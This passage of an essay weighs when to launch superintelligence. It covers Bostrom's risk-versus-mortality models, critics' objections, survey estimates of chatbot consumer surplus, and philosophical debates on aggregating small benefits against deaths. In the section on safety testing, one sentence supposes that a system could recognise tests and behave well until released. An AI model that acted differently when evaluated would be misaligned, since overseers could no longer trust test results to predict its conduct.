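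A critic on the forum where Bostrom posted the paper worried that the launch would never come. If the model gives a wait of three years, the critic argued, people could run it again next year, count whoever is alive then, and get another three-year wait. But if safety research has made progress by then, the launch risk is lower, so the remaining wait is shorter. The rule depends only on the current risk and the yearly rates, and it gives the same launch date each time unless those rates change.

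### Why humanity's best date is later than a person's

The earlier model of humanity's survival had the same structure. With a launch risk that started at 20% and fell by a tenth each year, humanity did best to wait about 30 years, until the risk was around 1%. The people now alive do best to wait 8 months. The AI is equally dangerous in both calculations, but the waits differ because humanity had a 0.1% chance of dying out each year, while each person in Bostrom's model has a 2.5% chance of dying each year.

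An earlier paper, Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021), also found that actors who value their own survival should take bigger gambles than humanity should. Binder adds that spreading safety techniques may therefore not always reduce existential risk. The threshold rule suggests one reason. Suppose a company would launch once the risk fell to 18.6%, and a new technique halves the risk from 50% to 25%. The company would still wait for 18.6%, so the technique would bring the launch forward by about six and a half years without making it safer.

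Even on the person-affecting view, the best length for a pause also depends heavily on the assumed death rate. The hazard of 1/40 is more than three times the actual yearly rate, which is about 0.75% of the people now alive. Using the actual rate in the threshold rule lowers the acceptable risk from 18.6% to about 6%. Getting down to that level from 20% would take more than 11 years, instead of 8 months. The death rate rises as the people in the calculation grow older, so the best wait is nearer ten years.

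### Discounting, better lives and risk aversion

Bostrom then adds complications one at a time. The table shows how they change the wait when safety improves by 10% a year.

| Assumptions | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| Later years discounted at 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Discounting, and life twice as good after launch | None | 6.7 years |
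| Both of these, and diminishing value of extra life | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

Discounting favours waiting because most of the benefit is far away. At 3% a year, an average of 1,400 more years is worth about 33 years of life today, and an average of 40 is worth about 18. A successful launch makes the remaining life less than twice as valuable, instead of 35 times as valuable. By Bostrom's formula, the highest acceptable risk in a choice between launching now and never launching falls from 97% to about 44%.

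The prospect of a better life after launch favours a shorter wait, because people want the improvement to start soon. It can even reverse the effect of discounting, because an impatient person cares little about what happens in a thousand years but dislikes postponing a better life. With an initial risk of 50%, raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 5% lengthens the wait from 10.4 to 12.5 years if life is equally good before and after launch, but shortens it from 7.7 to 5.7 years if life becomes twice as good.

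The prospect of a better life after the launch justifies a shorter wait, but only up to a point. Even if that life were infinitely good, with a 3% discount rate and safety improving by 10% a year, launching immediately would be the better choice only if the risk were below about 34%. Someone facing a 50% risk would do better to wait a few years and have a greater chance of reaching that life.

Bostrom also allows for each extra year of life adding less value than the one before. Few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled the rest of their life or killed them at once. Drawing on studies in health economics, he assumes that the value of a lifespan is proportional to its length raised to the power 0.74. A lifespan twice as long is then about 1.7 times as valuable, and one 35 times as long is about 14 times as valuable. The studies covered lifespans that people can realistically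 expect, so extending their results to 1,400 years is a guess.

Even with all these adjustments, people would still accept large risks. If safety improves by 10% a year, anyone starting from a risk of 50% or more would launch once the risk of killing everyone fell to about 21%. If safety improves by 50% a year, that figure drops to about 4%. The speed of safety research therefore affects how much risk people accept more than most of Bostrom's assumptions about the value of life do, but nobody has measured that speed for superintelligent AI, which doesn't exist yet.

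### Moving fast, then pausing

The models so far assume that safety improves at a steady rate and that people could launch superintelligence today. Bostrom next divides the wait before launch into the time until a system is ready and a deliberate pause afterwards. He expects safety research to speed up once the system exists, because researchers can study it directly, test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with their work. He then expects progress to slow again after they have solved the easiest problems.

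In one scenario, the system is five years away and the launch risk falls by 10% a year until then. Once the system is ready, the risk falls by 70% a year for about four months, 25% a year for the next year, 10% a year for five years, and 2% a year after that. If the risk starts at 50%, it is about 30% when the system is ready, 21% after the first four months, and 15% a year later. Bostrom finds that it is best to launch at the end of that year, after a pause of 1.3 years. If the initial risk is 20%, a pause of under four months is enough.

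He also asks what people should do if they could build the system sooner. In the same scenario with a 20% initial risk, they should skip the five-year wait, then pause for 1.3 years. They would launch 3.7 years earlier than planned, at a risk of about 10% instead of 8%. In this model, the lives saved by launching earlier outweigh the added risk.

Bostrom advises moving quickly towards a capable system and being ready to slow down before releasing it widely, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The case for hurrying depends on the rapid safety progress he expects once the system exists. If researchers cannot safely study the finished system, or its makers release it as soon as it works, people will have taken the extra risk of hurrying without the pause that justified it.

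Safety tests could help them decide when to end the pause. In Bostrom's testing model, the new system's initial risk is unknown and equally likely to be any of seven values between 1% and 99%. Researchers run a test each time safety work cuts the risk by another fifth. The system's probability of failing equals its current risk, so it is more likely to pass as it becomes safer.

Suppose a system is equally likely to carry a risk of 5% or 80%. If it passes one test, the chance that it is the safer kind rises from 50% to about 83%. The best plan is therefore a rule for responding to test results instead of a fixed launch date, since several passes in a row justify an earlier launch and repeated failures justify a longer wait. Bostrom warns that testing is useful only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results. His models also assume that test results reflect how a system will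 behave after release, but a system that could recognise a test and behave well until its release might pass every one.

Bostrom lists many ways a pause could go wrong and says the models do not by themselves support any particular policy.

### Longer lives without superintelligence

The case for haste weakens if people can live much longer without superintelligence, as Bostrom accepts. He writes that if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90% within five years, it might make sense to launch superintelligence in 50 years, when the risk could be minimal. Most people alive today could expect to survive until then.

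This effect can be strong under the threshold rule. If the risk from launching AI fell by 10% a year, cutting people's yearly risk of death from 2.5% to 0.25% would lower the launch threshold from 18.6% to about 1.7%. Starting from a 50% launch risk, it would then take about 32 years to reach the threshold instead of 9.4.

Bostrom also models a case in which mortality drops only once the system is ready, to the level he expects after a successful launch. At a 3% discount rate, this lengthens the best pause only moderately, because safety research slows down soon after the system exists and impatient people still want the better life that a launch would bring. At 1.5%, the pause can become very long if the risk remains high.

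Several forum readers thought this should have been central to the paper. They pointed out that Bostrom explores safety progress in great detail but never estimates how likely treatments for ageing are to arrive within 20 or 40 years without superintelligence. He replied that longevity research has been slow and that expensive treatments might not reach most of the world, but agreed that progress would be a good reason to wait longer. AI short of superintelligence might also help, which he sees as another reason to pause late instead of early.

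He gave a similar answer about preserving the brain after death, the option that Yudkowsky and Soares recommend. He sees a reasonable chance that existing methods preserve people well enough for later revival, but almost nobody uses them. If many people used them and they worked, deaths during a delay would be a much smaller loss.

Bostrom thinks delay can also become more dangerous, because AI systems just short of superintelligence could spread the ability to make biological weapons or help start a major war. He considers a sudden rise in deaths at that stage more likely than a sudden fall, since new medicines need long trials before they can save many lives. In his model, doubling the death rate modestly shortens the best pause.

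### Who gains most from haste

The best launch date for each person depends on their risk of dying. Under the threshold rule, if safety improves by 10% a year, someone with a 6% chance of dying in the next year should accept a launch risk of about 36%, while someone with a 0.5% chance should wait until the risk falls to about 4%. Bostrom concludes that people who are old, ill, poor or unhappy have more reason to want an early launch, because they have less to lose or may not live to see a later one.

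Many philosophers and economists accept prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is worse off. Bostrom argues that this view favours an earlier launch. He notes that poorer people have less time to wait. Populations in poor countries are younger, but life expectancy there is so much lower that people have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries.

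The argument depends on who counts as worse off. If it is those with the fewest years left, old people deserve extra weight, which favours haste. If it is those who have lived the fewest years, young people do, which favours waiting. Bostrom rejects the second answer, using the example of a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 unless they receive a treatment that would let them live to 50. There is only one dose, and he doubts that the 10-year-old has the stronger claim merely for having lived less long.

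Bostrom also assumes that everyone receives the life-extending treatments. If only half of humanity received them, the average person would still gain from a launch at any risk below about 94%, but the people left out would face the same danger without benefiting. If those people are mostly poor, giving priority to the worst off becomes a reason to wait, at least until they can be sure of getting the treatments. Bostrom sets aside this wider question of who benefits.

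Some people think that a life of about seventy years is complete, and that extra years add little. Bostrom compares such a life to a cup that is already full. If this view is right, the 1,400 years lose most of their value, and the young could lose a lot from an early launch because they have not yet had their seventy years. The best launch date is then much later. For a young person who would probably reach seventy anyway, superintelligence could bring little more than a better life, so a 5% improvement would justify a risk of only about 5%.

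Bostrom answers that people may undervalue old age because it now brings illness, loneliness and the loss of friends. If people regained their health and their friends and family also lived longer, many of the reasons for thinking that seventy years is enough would disappear. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The patients valued staying alive, even in poor health. But their choice involved only a few months of life, so the study offers little evidence about whether people would value a second or a tenth century.

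### What a count of life-years leaves out

Haggstrom is alarmed that Bostrom, an influential thinker about existential risk, published such an analysis. Bostrom states openly that he counts only existing people and leaves future generations for later work. Haggstrom thinks this lets Bostrom disown any reckless conclusion as a mere calculation. He holds Bostrom responsible for choosing to study this question first, when a misaligned superintelligence might arrive before anyone gets to the question of future generations.

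Haggstrom's second objection applies even if only existing people count. Bostrom mostly measures how long and how well people live, but people also care about other things, including what happens after they die. If people were asked what risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, Haggstrom expects most would reject the question rather than name even 1%. He has no survey to support this, but the coin toss in Bostrom's paper suggests the same conclusion. Haggstrom also criticises Bostrom for not discussing whether imposing the risk should require people's consent.

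Bostrom considers how much people care about one another. An old woman may want a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, while they may want an earlier one for hers, and he thinks these wishes roughly cancel out. No opposing wish cancels out a wish for humanity to continue. In the forum discussion, Bostrom acknowledged that this wish would need a separate analysis of how to minimise existential risk, which he had set aside. He also said that he was examining the person-affecting view as one part of what might be a more plausible mixture of views, not endorsing it as the whole truth.

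Another commenter argued that the same reasoning would have led earlier generations to gamble everything on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom's simplest formula justifies such a gamble only if the probability of success is at least 3%. But under that formula, people in 1800 should have accepted an offer of 1,400 years of life at a 95% risk of extinction. Everyone born since would then have had at most a 5% chance of existing. On the person-affecting view, this is no loss, which many people will see as a reason to reject the view.

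The two sides also disagreed about how much people care about the distant future. Bostrom pointed out that governments spend far more on their current citizens than on nuclear waste or climate change, and often leave debts to later generations. His critic replied that caring less about future people is very different from not minding if humanity dies out. A defender of the person-affecting view cited research by Schubert and colleagues, in which people did not rate human extinction as uniquely bad when asked about it in the simplest terms. This is evidence that many people are not longtermists, but it does not show that they give future generations no weight.

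One of the sharpest objections responds to a footnote in the paper, where Bostrom writes that the risk of doom can also stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies. On this reading, a 97% chance that everyone dies is equivalent to killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. A forum reader argued that almost everyone would find the certain killing monstrous, yet anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should consider the gamble worse, because it will probably leave no survivors to rebuild.

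In reply, he said that the simplest model shows only when a launch raises life expectancy, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. He also saw a moral difference between killing people chosen by lottery and allowing technological progress to continue. The lottery would create extreme inequality between the survivors and the dead, while a shared gamble would have the same outcome for everyone. The critic answered that the more complicated models have the same problem at lower risks. At the 18.6% threshold, the equivalent would be killing about 1.5 billion people so that the rest could live longer.

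The distinction between killing and allowing progress may explain part of the horror, but the models don't include it, and launching an AI that might kill everyone is also an act. The objection is most convincing against treating the calculation as a complete guide. A count of the years lived by existing people cannot distinguish between losing most of humanity for certain and taking an equally large chance of losing everyone, and that difference matters most to people who care about the future.

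The models also leave out outcomes worse than death. Some forum readers feared that a superintelligence, or the people who controlled it, might keep humans alive in permanent misery or servitude. If a failed launch gave everyone 1,400 years as bad as the years after a successful launch would be good, the highest acceptable risk of failure in the simplest model would fall from 97% to about 49%.

Even modest concern for future generations can justify a much later launch. One forum reader considered people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for later generations. If the risk at launch starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, the best launch date for existing people alone is 9.4 years away. By Bostrom's formula, they could wait about 20 years before losing a tenth of their expected lifespan, and the longer wait would cut the risk at launch from 18.6% to about 6%.

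## How much everyday improvements add up to, and whether they may be added

Unlike longer lives or extinction, everyday improvements from AI have already begun. More than 1 billion people use ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), and economists can ask users what it is worth to them. Even a small benefit to each person can add up to a very large total across so many people. Someone who doubts that large-scale outcomes outweigh everyday improvements can therefore argue that a benefit people have measured deserves more weight than a catastrophe whose probability they have only guessed.

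### What chatbots are worth to their users

Consumer surplus is the value people get from something beyond what they pay for it. It is a useful measure for chatbots because most users pay little or nothing, so GDP barely reflects the benefit they get. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked American users whether they would give up ChatGPT, Claude and every similar tool for a month in return for a payment. Each person saw one amount, chosen at random from seven between $1 and $500. The researchers used the share who accepted each amount to estimate how much the average user would need to be paid to go without the tools.

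| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People surveyed | 1,491 | 1,908 |
| Average payment needed for a month without AI | $98 | $124.50 |
| Median payment needed | About $3 | About $11 |
| American users aged 18 to 64 | 99 million | 115 million |
| Consumer surplus per year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

In an earlier article, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025), Collis and Brynjolfsson estimated a consumer surplus of $97 billion for 2024, compared with about $7 billion in American revenue for four of the main companies. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* reports that a further survey in July 2026 raised the figure to $183 billion. The growth since March came from new users, while the value each user put on the tools fell slightly.

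Most of the surplus goes to a minority of users who value AI very highly. The median user would give it up for a month for about $11. If everyone valued it at that amount, the March total would be about $16 billion a year, less than a tenth of the published figure, which is based on the average. About 12% of people turned down even $500, and the researchers counted no one's value as more than that, so the true total could be higher.

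The true value could also be lower. Nobody in the survey gave up AI or received the money, and people often answer differently when nothing depends on their answers. The participants came from an online panel, so they may like digital tools more than most users do. They also imagined losing AI while everyone else kept it, so part of the $124.50 may reflect a fear of falling behind colleagues. That fear would not arise if a delay applied to everyone.

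American health economists often value a QALY, a year in full health, at $100,000 to $150,000. At that rate, the average user's $1,500 a year is worth roughly 1% to 1.5% of a QALY, or about four or five days of healthy life. The median user's gain is worth 8 to 12 hours.

Chat records suggest that most of this benefit is ordinary help. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Study* reports that researchers from OpenAI and Harvard analysed about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations from May 2024 to June 2025 and found that more than 70% of use was unrelated to work. Practical guidance made up 29% of use, and looking for information and writing 24% each, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. Tutoring alone accounted for about a tenth of messages. The same three uses still led in 2026, though OpenAI finds that images and other media are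 growing fastest. Anthropic (2026) found that personal use of its chatbot, Claude, rose from 35% to 42% of conversations between November 2025 and February 2026.

The companies have a commercial interest in these figures, and OpenAI's cover only accounts that individuals manage themselves. They also count messages regardless of how much each one helped, so a recipe and advice that gets someone to hospital in time could each count as one message of "practical guidance".

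### When more output does not reach anyone

Counting AI's output can exaggerate its benefits further. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 software developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. It compared developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers in the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools.

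Developers who used every generation of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, wrote about 17 times as many lines of code. They recorded 180% more sets of changes, but worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases. Across four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, new apps had become more common, but total use of newly launched apps had not risen in any of the four. A growing share of new apps failed to find even a modest audience.

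Demirer and colleagues blame the work that people still do, such as reviewing code and preparing it for release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, where zero would mean that neither could replace the other at all. At that elasticity, if code and human work carried equal weight at one stage of production, doubling the code would raise that stage's output by 21%, and an unlimited supply of code would raise it by only 26%.

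The study could not include software that companies build for their own use, and it measured quality only indirectly, through ratings and downloads. New apps may also need more time to find users. Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers expect better AI to ease the bottlenecks. A superintelligence might remove most of them, but a system that does a hundred times as much work would not necessarily bring people a hundred times the everyday benefit. Surveys of consumer surplus are more reliable here because the answers come from the people who are supposed to benefit.

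### A percentage point of risk against a better year

Suppose that 1.2 billion people use AI and that it makes each year of their lives 1% better, which is about what the average American user's answer implies. The total gain is 12 million QALYs a year. Suppose also that 8 billion people each have 40 years left, and that each year counts as one QALY. One percentage point of extinction risk is then an expected loss of 1% of 320 billion QALYs, or 3.2 billion. The users' gains would take about 267 years to balance that loss.

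If AI instead made everyone's year 5% better, the gain would be 400 million QALYs a year, and 8 years would be enough. The general formula is

years needed = (risk × people × years left)/(people who benefit × yearly gain).

Hardly anyone alive today will live through most of those 267 years. If only existing people count, the smaller gain adds up to 480 million QALYs over 40 years, enough to offset an extinction risk of 0.15 percentage points. Over the same period, the larger gain would offset a risk of 5 percentage points, close to the 4.8% that Bostrom's formula gave.

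A one-year delay, however, gives up only one year of gains, so the answer depends on how much risk that year removes.

| Extinction risk removed by a year's delay | Expected life-years saved | Years of a 1% gain for 1.2 billion users | Years of a 5% gain for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 3.2 billion | 267 | 8 |
| 0.1 points | 320 million | 27 | 0.8 |
| 0.01 points | 32 million | 2.7 | 0.08 |
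| 0.001 points | 3.2 million | 0.27 | 0.008 |

Waiting a year is worthwhile if the number in the relevant column is above 1. The delay must remove about a 1-in-27,000 chance of extinction to offset the smaller gain, and a 1-in-800 chance to offset the larger one.

The two gains differ by a factor of 33, while the rows of the table differ by a factor of 1,000, and nobody has measured which row is right. Someone who thinks a year of safety work has a one in ten chance of removing a full percentage point of risk, and will otherwise remove none, should use the second row. That person would wait if the smaller gain were at stake but release if the larger one were.

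If survivors could expect Bostrom's 1,400 years instead of 40, a percentage point of risk would mean an expected loss of 112 billion life-years, and even a 5% gain for everyone would take 280 years to offset that loss. The comparison so far leaves out the deaths that a better system might prevent.

The figure of 12 million QALYs probably overstates the loss from most delays, because people would keep the AI they already have. Between July 2025 and March 2026, the monthly value that the average American user placed on AI rose by $26.50. That increase is about $320 a year, or 0.2% to 0.3% of a QALY, and it may have come from people finding new uses for old tools. A superintelligence could add far more than recent models have, so these figures don't set an upper limit. But they suggest that a 5% gain for everyone would be much larger than any gain economists have yet measured from chatbots.

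### Many small gains against one great loss

The 12 million QALYs are spread across all users. Each gains the equivalent of three or four days of healthy life a year, while someone who dies in a catastrophe loses decades. Weighing the sum of these small gains against deaths is a form of aggregation that many philosophers think is sometimes wrong.

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon imagines an accident in the transmitter room of a television station. Equipment has fallen on a man named Jones, crushing his hand and giving him extremely painful electric shocks. Rescuers can free him only by turning off the transmitter for 15 minutes during a World Cup match that has an hour left. Waiting would not make his injury worse, but the pain would continue. Scanlon thinks the rescuers should free him at once, however many people are watching.

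Under Scanlon's contractualism, an act is wrong if individuals could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. Jones can object to an hour of agony, while a viewer can object only to missing part of a match. The number of other viewers doesn't strengthen that viewer's objection.

Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, describes a case closer to the saved hours. A bystander sees a driverless train heading for an unconscious man and can stop it by pulling a lever, which will make all the passengers late. It seems wrong not to pull the lever, however many passengers there are. Curran gives two common explanations. The first is that no single person suffers the sum of the delays, so it shouldn't be treated as one enormous harm. The second is that weighing lateness against the man's life seems to disrespect him, because it fails to take seriously how much he stands to lose.

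Norcross (1997) takes the other side in *Comparing harms*. He considers whether someone may kill an innocent person to end a vast number of headaches that would otherwise last another hour. A consequentialist, who judges acts only by how good their outcomes are, would decide by which outcome is worse. Norcross thinks enough headaches can outweigh a death.

One argument that enough minor harms can be worse than a death proceeds in small steps. One death seems less bad than a million people losing both legs. That seems less bad than some much larger number of people each losing one leg, and so on through broken arms and sprained ankles down to headaches. If every step is right, and "worse than" carries over from one step to the next, some enormous number of headaches is worse than one death. Anyone who disagrees must reject a particular step or deny that the comparisons carry over, and both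 are hard to do.

Norcross also compares the headaches with speed limits. A lower national limit would save lives, yet most people think a government may keep a higher one because it is convenient. This is good evidence that people let small benefits outweigh some deaths. But the speed limit case differs from Scanlon's because most people on the road share both the convenience and the danger, while Jones suffers for the sake of viewers who are in no danger.

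### Letting only comparable losses compete

Voorhoeve (2015) defends a position between these two in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*. A health manager can either save one young adult from death or prevent some number of others from becoming paraplegic. Voorhoeve thinks enough cases of paraplegia should take priority over the one life, but no number of mild headaches should.

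In his view, each person has a claim to be helped, and that claim is stronger the more they would gain and the worse off they would otherwise be. A claim counts only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim on the other side. The manager then adds up the claims that count and chooses the option that satisfies the greatest total.

Voorhoeve decides which claims count by asking what people may do for themselves. Someone who could use their own money to save a dying stranger may instead use it to avoid becoming paraplegic, but not to avoid a headache. Of these two threats, therefore, only paraplegia can compete with the stranger's death.

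Voorhoeve reports an online survey of 532 people, mostly philosophy students at the London School of Economics and members of a philosophers' mailing list. About 64% gave the pair of answers that fits his view. Another 31% would save the one life in both cases, and only about 5% thought enough headaches could outweigh that life. The sample is far from representative, and Voorhoeve expects people interested in the topic were more likely to answer.

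This view supports the ranking when the choice is between preventing a certain death and giving people more convenience. Most people would probably agree that someone who could save a stranger's life by giving up an hour a week for a year ought to do it. A saved hour a week therefore fails Voorhoeve's test, and even a billion such claims count for nothing against the death. Relief from constant severe pain might pass the test, so if a system brought such relief to millions of people, that benefit should be weighed even against lives.

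Tomlin (2017) argues in *On Limited Aggregation* that the middle view has trouble staying consistent. Suppose a lost finger can compete with a lost leg, and a lost leg with a death, but a lost finger cannot compete with a death. A rescuer who can save either a thousand people's fingers or one person's leg should save the fingers. But if one dying person is added to each side, the fingers no longer count, because there is a death on the other side, while the leg still does. The rescuer should now save the leg, even though both sides changed in the same way. In *The relevance view*, Mann defends the middle view against Tomlin's criticisms.

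Ties cause further difficulty. In *Tie-breaks and Two Types of Relevance*, Hart argues that the standard versions cannot match people's intuitions about ties without conflicting with those intuitions in other important cases. If two release dates for an AI system carried exactly the same risk of catastrophe, a billion saved hours would seem a good reason to choose the earlier one. Anyone defending a theory that ignores those hours whenever lives are at stake would need to explain why they count here.

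### When the loss is only a risk

Jones is already in agony, and the man on the track will certainly die if the train goes on. But releasing a superintelligence would expose everyone to some chance of death, and a tiny chance of death gives each person only a small claim. One percentage point of extinction risk lowers each person's life expectancy by 146 days, while 0.001 points lowers it by about three and a half hours. Many people would accept the smaller risk to save an hour every week.

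People who use AI can weigh their own gains against their own risk, without counting anyone else's gains. A user whose year becomes 1% better gains the equivalent of 3.65 days, which is enough to offset an extra extinction risk of up to about 1 in 4,000. If every person gained at least as much as they risked, nobody would have a complaint against release before the outcome was known, and the dispute over whether gains may be added across people would not arise.

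In the earlier comparison, though, 6.8 billion people faced the risk without using AI at all. A theory that forbids all adding across people might instead choose the option that avoids the strongest individual complaint. When the risk is small, that complaint comes from users who would miss out if release were delayed. Once the risk exceeds about 1 in 8,000, it comes from non-users, who face the danger without benefiting. Adding everyone's expected gains and losses would rule out release at a lower risk, about 1 in 27,000, because there are nearly six non-users for every user. Between these two levels of risk, only the theory that forbids adding favours release.

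In *Great harms from small benefits grow*, Norcross (1998) argues that most people already accept two claims that conflict with the view that no number of headaches can be worse than a death. The first is that one death is better than exposing five million people to a one-in-a-million risk of death each, which would kill five of them on average. The second is that five million such risks are better than five million day-long headaches, since each person would sensibly prefer the risk. Together, these claims imply that one death is better than five million such headaches.

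A philosopher who wants to limit aggregation can reject either claim, but each choice has an unwelcome consequence. If we judge by each person's prospects beforehand (ex ante), a one-in-a-million risk of death is far too small to outweigh a certain death. The rescuer should then save the one person and leave five million others at risk, although about five of them will probably die. If we judge by what will happen to people (ex post), the five expected deaths easily outweigh the headaches, so everyone must put up with a headache, although each of them would rather take the risk.

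### Whether the limits also rule out sums over future people

The strongest longtermist arguments add up tiny chances of helping enormous numbers of people. Curran argues that anyone who rejects adding up headaches or late trains must often reject adding up these chances too.

In her main example, a philanthropist called Arthur can pay for a treatment that is almost certain to save ten dying patients, or he can fund AI security research. Everyone in a country of 100 million people faces a one-in-a-million risk of dying in an AI catastrophe, and the research would halve that risk. In expectation, the research saves 50 lives and the treatment saves ten.

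If we judge by each person's prospects, a patient gains an almost certain rescue, while everyone else gains a one-in-two-million chance of escaping death. Curran tests whether such a small claim can compete with a much larger one by imagining Harry, who sees a child choking across a road. Crossing carries a very small risk that a car he cannot see will kill him. She thinks Harry must still help, so a tiny risk of death cannot compete with a child's likely death. By the same reasoning, Arthur must pay for the treatment.

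Arthur could instead consider the outcome. An AI catastrophe would kill all 100 million people or none of them, so he can be almost certain that the research will save nobody. Each potential victim's claim therefore shrinks to a one-in-two-million chance of being saved, and Curran concludes that these claims still cannot compete with the patients' claims. If each person's risk were independent, about 100 people would die without the research and about 50 with it, and Arthur could tell the ten patients that he had let them die to save 50 others.

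Someone could avoid this conclusion by first comparing the full harms, death against death, and only then discounting them by their probability. The 100 million claims would then count, and together they would outweigh the ten. Curran objects with the example of a proposed flight path over a remote island where one person lives. It would greatly shorten many journeys but carry a tiny risk that a plane falls on the islander. Under this procedure, no number of shorter journeys could justify the route, because inconvenience is too minor a harm to weigh against death. The same rule would forbid releasing any AI that had even the slightest chance of killing someone, whatever convenience it offered.

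Curran's argument can turn a longtermist case for delay into a case for release. With 100 trillion people still to come, lowering extinction risk by 1 in 80 million was enough to make up for losing a year of cures and saved hours. For someone who will live 70 years, that reduction is worth about 28 seconds of life. The man who dies of a heart attack while waiting for a cure loses ten years. If claims to 28 seconds are too small to count against his, they do not justify delay even when 100 trillion people have them.

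His claim looks much weaker before anyone knows who will die. In that example, heart disease killed one person in a thousand during the year of delay, so each person's expected loss was 3.65 days. That is far more than 28 seconds but far less than a certain loss of ten years. Which claims can compete therefore depends partly on whether people judge the prospects they all share or the deaths that will almost certainly follow.

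The size of the reduction matters even more. If a year's delay removed a full percentage point of extinction risk, every future person would gain an expected eight months. Someone who could save a stranger only by taking a 1% risk of death may well be allowed to refuse, so claims of this size could probably compete even with a death. If so, the limits on aggregation let longtermists add these claims together, and 10¹⁴ of them outweigh almost anything on the other side. Such limits therefore act as a threshold on the size of each claim, and future people's claims may go from counting for nothing to deciding everything once they cross it.

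Critics of Curran point out that some dangers to humanity may be quite large, unlike the one-in-a-million risk in her example. She replies that what matters is how much an action can reduce the danger, and that people can rarely influence the far future with much certainty. Her reply is convincing for a single donor like Arthur, but less so for a government deciding whether anyone may release a superintelligence, because that decision could change the risk by far more than a donation would.

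Curran also assumes that future people have the same kind of claim to help as anyone alive now. Many philosophers doubt this, because today's choices affect who will ever be born, and someone who is never born isn't there to complain. Her objection does not depend on these doubts, because even if future people's claims count fully, a tiny change in their prospects gives them only a weak claim. In *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, she argues that contractualism in particular is largely incompatible with longtermism.

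Curran accepts that her argument could instead count against limits on aggregation. By the same reasoning, many ordinary precautions against natural disasters seem unjustified, because they also give each person a very small chance of being saved. She still thinks a plausible moral theory should forbid letting the train kill the man and should at least permit work on catastrophic risks, but she suggests that no theory may be able to do both consistently.

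## Whether large-scale outcomes grow out of everyday effects

The comparisons so far weigh everyday improvements against survival or the end of most disease. Some researchers think the two should not be separated. A country's life expectancy rises because millions of patients take a treatment, and its economy changes because millions of firms alter how they work. If most large-scale outcomes arise this way, they depend largely on everyday choices about how to use AI, and less on when any one system is released.

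### A powerful technology that spreads slowly

The best-known version of this view is the essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They compare AI to electricity and expect it to have profound effects, but over decades. In their newsletter of the same name, they argued in September 2025 that people feel the benefits and harms of AI when it is used, which can be long after a laboratory has developed it, so governments, companies and individuals have many chances to influence the result.

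The two divide this process into four stages. Narayanan illustrates them with software in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*. Researchers develop a capability, such as a language model that can write code. A company turns it into a product, such as a code editor. Individuals learn to make simple apps with it. In the last stage, organisations, laws and habits adapt, and software might become highly personalised. A better model speeds up the first stage but has little effect on the last. Air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the drawbacks of not modernising it are obvious.

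A company can offer a new capability to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but few may use it. Nearly a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. A survey by the American Medical Association found that most doctors used AI, but many of those uses were routine, such as transcribing dictated notes. The share of doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. In 2024, about 40% of American adults used generative AI, according to Narayanan's slides, but it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

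Some barriers are easier to remove than those in air traffic control. OpenAI's GPT-5 began choosing automatically when to use a thinking model, and use of those models rose sharply. That one product change removed most of the obstacle. A hospital that has to retrain its staff, or a court that needs a new law, can't change so quickly.

The evidence from 2026 also shows wide use and modest effects. The studies by Brynjolfsson, Demirer and their colleagues showed that chatbots kept gaining American users, but that large increases in code led to much smaller increases in published software. In a May 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan cite the journalist Derek Thompson, who described an American economy with average growth, unemployment below 5%, and rising employment and wages even in jobs that seemed vulnerable to automation. This evidence fits their theory, but it would also fit the early years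 of a much faster transformation.

### How a cure reaches patients

Medical benefits, which dominated the calculations about people now alive, have to pass through the same stages. An AI system might identify a promising heart drug in an afternoon, but the drug can't extend anyone's life until doctors have tested it, a regulator has approved it and clinics can supply it. MacAskill expects drug development to speed up less than mathematics or computer science, because it depends on slow and expensive experiments. Official schedules also add delay. The American drug regulator held its key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine almost a month after the final trial results came out, possibly because it had to give at least 15 days' public notice.

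Bostrom's basic models assume that the death rate falls as soon as a launch succeeds. If cures instead took ten years to reach people, about 22% of those now alive would die first at his assumed death rate of 1/40 a year. The average remaining life after a successful launch would fall from 1,400 years to about 1,100. But the best launch date would hardly change, because the ten-year wait would follow a launch at any date. With safety improving by 10% a year, people should launch once the risk fell to 18.5%, instead of 18.6%.

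Slow delivery therefore weakens the ranking only slightly, provided the cures eventually arrive. Cutting a year from trials and delivery is another way to save lives. It brings a cure forward as much as launching a year earlier does, without adding to the launch risk. Hurried trials may miss a harmful side effect, but a bad drug is much less dangerous than a failed launch of superintelligence.

### Small harms that weaken a society

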